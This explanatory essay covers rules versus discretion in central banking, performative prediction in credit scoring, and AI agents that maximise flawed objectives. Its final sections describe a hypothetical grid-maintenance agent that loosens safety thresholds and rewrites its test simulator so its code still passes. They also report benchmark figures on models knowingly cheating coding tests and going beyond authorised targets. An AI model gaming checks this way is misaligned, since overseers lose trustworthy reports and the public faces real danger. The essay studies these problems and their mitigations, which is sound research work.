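| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| People expect the bank to break it, and it does | 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| People expect the bank to break it, but it keeps it | 2 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

Whatever people expect, the bank reduces the loss by choosing 2% inflation. People know this, so they expect 2%, and the result is the third row, where inflation is higher than in the first row and unemployment is no lower. This happens even though nobody is selfish or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. Each decision is the best available at the time, but the bank makes it after people have formed their expectations, when it can no longer influence them.

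In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, choosing the best action in each period gives the best overall result only if later policy does not affect what people do now, or if a change in what they do now would not affect welfare. Their argument also counters Fischer's point about discretion. A bank that is free to break its promise cannot achieve the outcome in the first row just by intending to keep it, because people have no reason to believe the promise.

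### When rules do better

Rules have an advantage over case-by-case decisions when people act on what they expect a planner to do and the planner will later be tempted to act differently. Rule consequentialists take promises seriously for much the same reason. The advantage is smaller when a shock surprises everyone, and there is none when the system cannot form expectations, as with the insects that multiplied in China under Mao.

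A planner that deals with the same people repeatedly may not need a formal rule. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the loss by 4 once, but if people never trust the bank again, the loss is 4 higher in every later year. A patient bank would keep its promise, although one facing an election or a change of leadership might not.

Fischer describes rules and discretion as the two ends of a range. A government can also give the bank a narrower objective than society's and leave the decisions to it. A bank told to minimise only (inflation)² would choose zero inflation, and people would believe it. Society's loss, measured by its own objective, would then be 20 instead of 24. But the bank would also ignore unemployment in a recession, when society would want it to help.

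Fixed rules do badly in events their designers did not foresee. In the autumn of 2008, as the financial crisis deepened, the Federal Reserve quickly cut its interest rate almost to zero and took extraordinary steps to stabilise the financial system. Jefferson concludes that policymakers should use simple rules as guides rather than follow them rigidly. To continue the example, suppose that following the rule turns out better than giving the bank a free hand by 4 in a normal year, but worse by 40 in a crisis. The rule is then worth having only if crises occur in fewer than one year in eleven.

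Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. They suggested that changes approved by Congress should take effect only after two years, and that institutions could make rules hard to change except in emergencies. An exception for emergencies could preserve most of a rule's benefit if the public can tell whether an emergency is real. If the bank could call any rise in unemployment an emergency, people would go back to expecting 2% inflation.

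## Credit scoring and predictions that change what they predict

Lucas warned that a change of policy alters the behaviour that economists' forecasts depend on. A bank faces a similar problem when it relies on credit scores, which are meant to predict whether a person will repay a loan. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so each lending decision changes the data used for the next.

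Much of the research on this feedback starts from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which examines whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group improve its members' scores.

### When more loans leave a group worse off

A bank that cares only about profit lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is high enough for the loan's expected gains to cover its expected losses. If this excludes most of a poorer group, a regulator might require the bank to lend to the same share of each group. A different rule, called equal opportunity, requires that among people who would repay, the bank approve the same share in each group.

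In the model, people who are refused a loan keep their old score. Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p,

expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Take an invented group of 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. A loan changes their expected scores by +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points respectively. The bank lends to the safest people first.

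| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 84% | 0 |
| 90% | −2.25 |

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and lends only to the first 20 people. A rule that raises the share of the group that gets loans to 50% helps the group. Above 56%, the group gains less than it would with no rule, and above 84% its average score falls. Requiring equal lending rates is most likely to raise lending too far when the group is small, because the bank then chooses the common rate mainly to suit the larger group.

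Liu and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the black group's average score, but equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lent more cautiously to everyone, and neither equal lending rates nor equal opportunity lowered the black group's average.

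These results are a poor argument against fairness rules in general. The repayment rates came from real data, but the 75 and 150 points did not, and being refused a loan does no harm in the model. Liu and colleagues also show that when a bank underestimates how well a group repays, it lends the group too little, so a rule that forces it to lend more is more likely to help.

They suggest directly maximising the group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This works only if someone can predict how loans will affect borrowers. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, offer a learning algorithm whose chance of returning a rule with unfair delayed effects stays below a limit the user sets. Given enough data, and under mild assumptions, it also finds a fair rule if there is one.

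### Stable models and optimal models

A bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalises this idea mathematically.

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Training picks the model θ with the lowest average loss, where the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case z. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of cases that results from using the model θ. The performative risk of a model is then

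PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model.

Suppose the share of borrowers who default is 10% plus half the predicted rate. The bank starts with old data, predicts 10%, and sees 15% default. It retrains, predicts 15%, and sees 17.5%. The next rounds give 18.75% and 19.4%, and the process settles at 20%, since 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. The forecast is then exactly right, so checking it against the outcomes would not reveal that it caused half the defaults.

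The stable model is not the optimal one here. If the loss is the squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, a prediction q that leads to a default rate d has an average loss of

(d − q)² + d(1 − d).

The first term is the error in the predicted rate. The second measures how unpredictable individual borrowers are, and it is small when nearly all default or nearly all repay. A model can therefore lower its loss by making people more predictable. The table adds a second case, in which the default rate is 40% plus half the predicted rate.

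| | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults start from 10%: stable | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Defaults start from 10%: optimal | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Defaults start from 40%: stable | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Defaults start from 40%: optimal | 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

In the first case, the optimal model happens to be good for borrowers because it halves the number of defaults. In the second, nine in ten borrowers default under the optimal model, whereas a prediction of 0% would have kept defaults at 40%. "Optimal" means only that the model minimises its loss, which is a different objective from maximising welfare.

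Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, derive this effect for a general model of the same kind. When a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely, minimising performative risk pushes both predictions and outcomes towards the extremes. But when a prediction makes the outcome less likely, in their one-period model, a forecaster who ignores this feedback can make more biased predictions, and shift outcomes further, than one who minimises performative risk.

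Stable models are at least easier to recognise than optimal ones. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produced. To confirm that a model is optimal, the bank would have to know how borrowers would react to every other model it might have used.

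### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the lending example ε is ½, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20%.

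Now suppose the feedback strength is 1.2, so defaults are 10% plus 1.2 times the predicted rate. Starting from a prediction of 10%, the default rate rises to 22%, then 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%. It stops rising only when it reaches 100%.

Strong feedback in the other direction makes predictions swing. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam, and that the chance of a jam is 66% minus 1.2 times the predicted chance. A prediction of 30% would be right. But if the app starts by predicting 35%, jams occur 24% of the time. If it then uses each observed rate as its next prediction, the rate rises to 37% and falls to 21%. The app overcorrects, as players do in the beer game, but here the cause is the strength of the drivers' reaction.

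Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together if the feedback is weak enough. When the feedback is stronger, their bound on the distance is loose. In the lending example, the bound is 50 percentage points, but the stable and optimal predictions differ by 20.

They also simulated a bank, using records of 18,357 borrowers. Applicants could alter three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming any more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to alter, but failed to settle when they were easy to alter.

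### Why accuracy is a poor guide

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two uses of prediction in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment as a result, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital looks wrong if staff respond with extra care and the patient stays well.

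A hospital that kept whichever model predicted more accurately could therefore drop the one that helped patients. It would do better to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the prediction, which requires a comparison group or a causal model.

A bank can deal with part of the problem by predicting default separately for each interest rate it might charge. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a harder problem remains, which is that customers may change their finances to get a better score. The bank also doesn't learn whether the people it turns away would have repaid a loan.

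### Learning from people who have already reacted

An organisation often tries a model on some people before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves upper limits on the error in generalising from such a trial when people in the trial, people outside it, or both react to the predictions. These limits rise with the share of people in the trial who changed in response. An employment office that gives training to more of its clients may help more of them, but it has weaker guarantees about its predictions for new clients.

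In the worst case, people in the trial behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks good in the trial and then fails. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the first model, fitted before anyone had reacted, and using the later data to estimate how many people react.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate one of their limits with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% confidence, the model's loss on new people would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Allowing for reactions contributed 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size contributed 0.01. The margin is wide, since a model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of about 0.69. They call the exercise a mere illustration. A real application would need records of past predictions, which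 are usually unavailable.

### Simulating the long run

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares short-term and long-term objectives in a simulated lending market of 12,000 men and 12,000 women. The simulation is based on American income data, and the men start out wealthier. A learning agent approves or refuses loans. People who repay grow wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is wealthy or has recently had loans approved. The table gives average results over ten runs for an agent that takes these effects into account.

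| What the agent pursues besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap between men and women | Men's gain in wealth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy men and women | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.0 |
| Highest total wealth | 4.7 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

The agent soon learned to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, and after that the requirement no longer affected it. But men applied more often, received about four times as many loans per person, and grew wealthier, while women gradually stopped applying. An agent that measured only its decisions about applicants could not detect this. Penalising the agent for the wealth gap nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about a third.

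Palit and colleagues recommend penalising the wealth gap, but the agent that did best at closing the gap was, unsurprisingly, the one trained to close it. A small gap also does not guarantee high welfare, since a bank can narrow it by lending less to men. Maximising total wealth, the objective closest to maximising total welfare, left a large gap in women's favour, although its results varied widely between runs.

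The most important assumption in this simulated market is that a default costs the bank money but leaves the borrower exactly as wealthy as before. Lending too much can therefore hurt only the bank, which rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues found. Each person's chance of defaulting also stays the same throughout, so high interest rates cannot cause defaults.

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) avoid trial and error by first estimating how scores respond to decisions. They then search for one fixed lending policy that leads to a chosen long-run distribution of scores from any starting point. The method assumes that scores keep responding to decisions in the same way for as long as the policy lasts.

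### Evidence from real lending

In all these lending studies, the data describing people at the start are real, but the researchers assume how those people react. Palit and colleagues explain that better evidence is hard to get because an ordinary credit dataset records what happened under a single lending rule and doesn't show how people would respond to another. Testing rules on real applicants would mean using some that the researchers expect to cause harm, which would be unethical and might break fair-lending law.

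A bank could run a milder experiment by randomly offering similar applicants slightly different interest rates and measuring how much the higher rate raises defaults. This would directly measure the feedback strength in the worked example. It would not show how people behave once everyone knows the rule, just as a trial in a few Chinese counties could not have shown how Beijing would change the grain quotas.

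### Looking further ahead with a guessed model

Suppose the bank has run such an experiment and estimates that the feedback strength is between 0.4 and 0.6. The default rate is again 10% plus the feedback strength times the predicted rate, and the bank starts by predicting 10%.

| Feedback strength | Defaults after one round | Defaults in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20% |
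| 0.6 | 16% | 25% |

The range is 2 percentage points wide after one round and more than 8 in the long run, because each round compounds the error in the guess. If the true strength were 0.8, half of all borrowers would eventually default.

A long-run forecast can still lead to a better decision than a short-run one, even though it is much less precise. Suppose a cap on interest rates would halve the feedback strength but also shut some people out of borrowing, a harm as bad as 4 extra percentage points of defaults. After one round the cap prevents only 2 to 3 points of defaults, so a regulator who looks no further would reject it. In the long run it prevents between 4.2 and 10.7 points, so it is worthwhile across the whole range. If the harm were equal to 6 points instead of 4, the decision would depend on which value in that range the regulator assumed.

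Stopping after one round also means guessing that later effects are too small to matter. Liu and colleagues defend their one-step model by arguing that institutions usually review their systems after a while, and that over longer periods other economic changes may outweigh the effects of lending. This is reasonable for a bank that can correct its rule next year, but less so if the people harmed in the meantime stop applying, because the bank will then have no data on them when it reviews the rule.

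Both forecasts also assume that the reaction is proportional to the prediction and stays the same over time. Trying more values of the feedback strength would not test these assumptions. Palit and colleagues therefore present their simulator as a way to compare objectives and learning methods, not as a universal recipe for long-term fairness.

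## AI agents that maximise a fixed but flawed objective

A bank can harm borrowers because it misjudges how they will react to its lending rules. An agent that predicts every reaction correctly can still do harm if its objective leaves out something people care about. Better forecasts would have helped the planners in most of the earlier cases, but they make this kind of agent more dangerous because it can use them to find new ways to score well on its flawed objective.

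*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software controlling a power grid. The utility company rewards it for keeping outages rare and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which cut the power when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns. It also rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes the tests.

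Suppose that the grid has 100 outages a year, and that looser thresholds would prevent 80 of them but create a 5% yearly chance of a collapse as damaging as 10,000 ordinary outages.

| | Outages the reward counts | Expected damage, in ordinary outages |
|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 100 | 100 |
| Looser thresholds | about 20 | 20 + (0.05 × 10,000) = 520 |

The reward counts a collapse the same as any other outage. The agent will loosen the thresholds even if it knows every figure in the table, because its objective is to lower the figures in the first column. A less capable agent would be safer. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone black out a region.

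Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The number of outages was a fair measure of the grid's health until the agent began lowering that number by any available means.

Most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and designers can usually correct the objective once they notice the problem. The company could forbid the agent to touch the thresholds or the simulator. But Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance, and a skilled agent could exploit any that the list missed.

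They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes without regard to how the agent brought them about. Their argument does not count against consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, because the designer in their model also cares only about outcomes. The danger comes from a powerful maximiser using an imperfect copy of what the designer wants as its decision procedure.

### How much information a safe objective needs

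In the model, an outcome is a complete history of what happens from now on, including every sensor reading and power cut. The true reward r assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1 for how good the designer would consider it. Nobody can write r down in full, so the designer gives the agent a proxy reward, r̂. The designer must choose r̂ without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected r̂.

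Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values. The first is the best an agent could do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The second is the result of perfectly maximising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot that pursued arbitrary patterns in its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them. The researchers assume that the second value is close to zero and the first is well above it, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two.

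Their theorem gives a minimum for I(r; r̂), the number of bits of information that r̂ contains about r, if the agent's expected true reward is to reach V:

I(r; r̂) ≥ D(V, b) / a

where

D(V, b) = V × log₂(V / b) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V) / (1 − b)).

Here b is the expected true reward from maximising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might face. The attainability, a, is the highest of these probabilities.

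With V = 0.5 and b = 0.001,

D = 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4.48 − 0.50 ≈ 4 bits.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Size as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | less than one letter |
| One in a thousand | 4,000 bits | a short paragraph |
| One in a million | 4 million bits | a novel |
| One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | a million novels |

A simple case shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent can bring about one outcome in a million, but the designer does not know which ones the agent can bring about. The agent works down the ranking given by r̂ until it reaches an outcome it can bring about, which takes about a million steps on average. The designer therefore needs a contingency plan with about a million entries, most of which the agent will never use. Picking a safe outcome for an entry takes about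 10 bits. Because the threshold is 0.5, only half of the entries have to be safe, so the requirement falls to about 4 bits per entry.

A yes-or-no judgment conveys at most one bit. If people taught the agent only through such judgments, at ten seconds each, 4 million judgments would take one person more than five working years, and 4 trillion would take more than five million. Supplying the minimum amount of information would not guarantee safety, because the designer could still supply the wrong information.

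### What the theorem assumes

The other numbers in the formula matter far less than attainability. If b were a millionth instead of a thousandth, D would rise only from 4 bits to 9. But nobody has measured attainability for a power grid, and it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If two histories count as different whenever one sensor reading differs in its last decimal place, the chance of producing any particular history is tiny.

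Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe objective for a coding agent might need a list of millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to specify. Terabytes seems too high an estimate of D. Fully describing one history may take that much, but the designer only has to pick out some safe history, which takes far fewer bits if many histories are safe.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in Leeds is bad would give the agent no reason to think that a blackout in York is bad. Real preferences are not independent in this way. A second theorem allows for some generalisation by dividing outcomes into groups whose members are all equally good. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of being able to reach some outcome in a group.

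This change could make a huge difference. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about each outcome in a group of a million. If these chances are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of being able to reach at least one of the outcomes, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 6. If the outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, the minimum stays at 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, but they assume the second case, on the grounds that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

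That is doubtful for the groups that matter most. "The grid runs much as it does today" covers a vast number of histories, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. The attainability of this group is therefore close to 1, so the minimum is about 4 bits. The problem would still be hard, because the second theorem takes the grouping as known. A real designer would have to convey to the agent what "much as it does today" means, including that the shutdowns should still work.

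Another assumption is that knowing which results an agent can bring about gives no information about how good those results are. In practice it probably gives some, because grid engineers have spent decades making the worst outcomes hard to reach.

Finally, the agent considered here maximises a fixed objective completely, whereas developers now often stop training an agent before it has fully optimised its reward, then deploy it without further learning. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly maximising anything once deployed, though some researchers fear that it may behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when this kind of system would be safe.

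The theorem is a good explanation of why it is hard to write a safe objective in advance for an agent whose abilities nobody can foresee. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because reasonable estimates of the attainability could differ by a factor of a million or more.

### What counts as a catastrophe

In November 2026, the same researchers proposed a different definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They start from the baseline value, which is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, but the harm may be slight, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure the degree of harm, they also use the orthogonal value, the value of a history unrelated to what people want.

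Marklund and colleagues use an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a player has spent months building a city. Replacing it with a random arrangement of blocks would destroy everything the player had achieved, because the arrangement would contain no parks or buildings. But a malicious agent could do worse, such as building a city of giant spiders for a player with a phobia of spiders. Marklund and colleagues want a scale that fits agents that are indifferent to people's wishes rather than hostile, so they use something like the random arrangement as the lower reference point.

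Performance is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

performance ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal value).

Suppose the grid is worth 100 to its users without the agent and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that causes a few extra local outages and lowers the value to 99 is 0.01-catastrophic. One that causes months of blackouts and lowers it to 20 is 0.8-catastrophic. An agent that raises the value to 105 when 130 was possible has done well, although under much of the earlier theory it would count only as suboptimal.

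The March theorem, as first published, used an agent perfectly pursuing an unrelated goal as its lower reference point. Because it is far from obvious what such an agent would achieve, Marklund and colleagues replaced this with a reference point that does not depend on any agent's behaviour.

A weakness of the new definition is that it can overlook a small risk of disaster, because it measures performance as an expected value, calculated before the outcome is known. Suppose a design has a 99% chance of raising the value of the grid to 110 and a 1% chance of reducing it to 0. Its expected value is 108.9, which is above the baseline, so under this definition the design is not catastrophic to any degree. A planner who wants to rule out such gambles needs a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes.

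### Earlier results on flawed objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled human value as a combination of attributes and found conditions under which every proxy that omits one attribute leads to disaster. Gao and co-authors (2022) measured how the losses grow when language models optimise a learned reward too hard. Skalse and co-authors (2022) called a proxy hackable if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one, and found that essentially all proxies are hackable, though this result does not distinguish a slight loss from a catastrophe.

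*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers whether testing an agent's values before deployment would help. It describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. The agent agrees exactly with its designers about the value of three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and an agent could agree with its designers about all but one of them and still choose a crash.

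Cross and colleagues also show that an agent can do harm even if its objective includes everything people care about. Suppose a restaurant's owners value customer satisfaction twice as much as the number of meals served, and their agent does the reverse. If satisfaction and meals can add up to at most 10, the owners would choose 10 units of satisfaction, worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses 10 units of meals, worth only 10 to them. If instead the squares of the two can add up to at most 100, both sides prefer a mixture, and the agent's choice is worth 17.9 to the owners, compared with a best possible 22.4. The owners lose half the value in the first case and a fifth in the second, so the harm from the same mistaken weighting also depends on which combinations are possible.

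These proofs show that catastrophic objectives can pass a strict test, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not show how likely training is to produce such an objective. In one proof, the dangerous objective matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst possible state, and there is no particular reason to expect training to create one. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is more informative about risk because it covers the average over all the situations the designer considers possible, but it needs the doubtful assumption about independent rewards.

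### How often current models exploit flawed tests

Coding benchmarks provide some evidence about how real agents treat a flawed objective. A model passes a task if its code passes automated tests, which are a proxy for solving the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally did so more.

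Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) published newer figures in September in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They examined 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks and counted an exploit only if there was evidence that the model had knowingly cheated to affect its grade. The table shows the results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Many of the exploits involved finding the official solution in the software project's stored history.

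| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Share with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The models did not all run under the same conditions, and some may have had easier access to the solutions. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task it used to pass, which removes the task from the comparison. This explains only a small part of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because the share still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both passed. Exploits were much rarer on some other sets of tasks.

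The reversal suggests that more capable models need not cheat more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a similar change in a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

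Luo and colleagues also tried to repair some of the tasks, and found that blocking the route a model had used could leave another route to the same solution. They had to test each repair with new attempts, and none of the attempts against the final versions reached the solution. A benchmark designer can keep making repairs like this because a missed loophole only produces a misleading score, but a power company that missed one might not be able to try again.

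### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with a poor objective can be useful if it optimises only a little. They give the agent a default way of choosing policies and make it maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the default).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent behaves as the default would and grows as the agent favours policies that the default would rarely choose. When the optimisation pressure, λ, is 0, the agent follows the default, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to maximising the proxy. The best solution gives each policy its default probability multiplied by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

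Suppose the grid agent has three possible plans. Leaving the grid alone has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0. Repairing weak power lines has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Loosening the thresholds has a proxy reward of 2 and a true value of −100. By default the agent loosens the thresholds once in 10,000 times and otherwise chooses the other two plans equally often.

| λ | Chance of repairing lines | Chance of loosening thresholds | Proxy reward | True value |
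|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.38% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 96% | 2.9% | 1.02 | −1.9 |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 1.81 | −81 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −100 |

A little optimisation pressure makes the useful plan more common while the dangerous one stays rare. With more pressure, the agent concentrates on whichever plan is scored highest by the proxy, and the true value falls sharply. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so a company that watched only the proxy would have no warning of this fall.

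Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' law. If some of the default policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the default. Their proof uses a proxy that mixes a scaled-down version of the true reward with random noise. A small amount of optimisation then helps on average because the noise favours no policy in particular. The outage count differs because it consistently rewards loosening the thresholds. The theorem gives no way to find the right λ. The best value in the table is about 2, but finding it requires the true values, which a real designer does not have.

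Brainard's central bank is cautious because it does not know how strongly its policy works. The grid agent can predict exactly what its plans will do, and caution is needed here because its designer has reason to doubt the objective. A limit on one kind of action, such as the cap on orders in the beer game, is a weaker safeguard here because the agent can search for a loophole in other kinds of action.

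### Restricting the search

Developers already keep agents near a default. When they train a language model with rewards, they often penalise it for straying from the model they started with, or they stop the training early. This requires a safe default. It also means the agent will rarely find a solution that the default would almost never produce, such as a cure nobody has thought of.

Quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the plans by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of what the default would do, and picks from that fraction at random. This makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default. With q = 10%, the grid agent loosens the thresholds one time in 1,000 and otherwise repairs the lines, which gives a true value of 0.90. With q = 1%, it loosens them one time in 100, and the true value falls to about zero.

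A quantiliser has one clear advantage over the penalty with λ. If loosening the thresholds had a proxy reward of 20 instead of 2, an agent with λ = 2 would almost certainly do it, but the quantiliser would do it no more often than before. However, small risks add up over many decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 risk of loosening the thresholds, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once, compared with 10% under the default.

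A designer can also penalise side effects by estimating how the world would look if the agent did nothing and subtracting points for any difference. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions, but has to choose how to measure the difference. If the company measures changes to physical equipment, the agent can loosen the thresholds without penalty, because that changes only software. If the company measures changes in the number of power cuts, it penalises the agent for repairs that prevent power cuts. A very broad measure might catch every dangerous change, but it would also discourage the large improvements people wanted from the agent.

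### Changing how people guide the agent

Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only when the designer must supply the objective in advance. They suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, from their feedback, their answers to its questions, and its own observations. In the simple case with one safe outcome in a thousand, the agent could first find out which outcomes it can bring about and then ask about them one at a time. It would need about 1,000 answers on average to find a safe one, instead of 4 million bits, because the designer would no longer have to plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible.

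Continual learning from people looks like the most promising way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it takes people's time and relies on their judgment. An engineer who is asked about a change to 3,000 sensor settings may not see the danger. The agent might also learn how to get approval instead of what people want, which can happen with assistants trained on users' approval. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual learning would prevent a catastrophe.

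Another option is to judge the agent's actions instead of their outcomes, for example by training it to imitate what good engineers do. An agent trained this way gets no reward for a low outage count, so it has no incentive to loosen the thresholds unless the engineers it imitates do. But people can only reward actions they recognise as good. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas someone who judges each step must already have some idea of which steps lead to a cure. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look acceptable.

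### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

A more radical proposal is to build a system that only predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. The training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the model treats people's goals and opinions as facts to explain instead of adopting them.

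The central requirement is that training never favours a predictor for the effects of its predictions. A bank that retrained its credit model on defaults the model had helped to cause would break this rule. A disinterested predictor may correctly forecast that publishing a prediction of a bank run would start one, but training has not shaped it to bring about that result or to avoid it.

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. They reason that causing serious harm despite this check would require coordinated errors across many questions,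 which training does nothing to encourage.

The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. The paper gives requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished method for doing it, and it does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate predictions.

Even with a perfect predictor, someone would still have to choose the objective. The utility company could ask the predictor how likely looser thresholds are to cause a collapse, and the predictor would have no incentive to slant its answer. But if the company then had another program carry out the plan with the fewest predicted outages, that program would loosen the thresholds unless someone had thought to list a collapse among the harms to check for.

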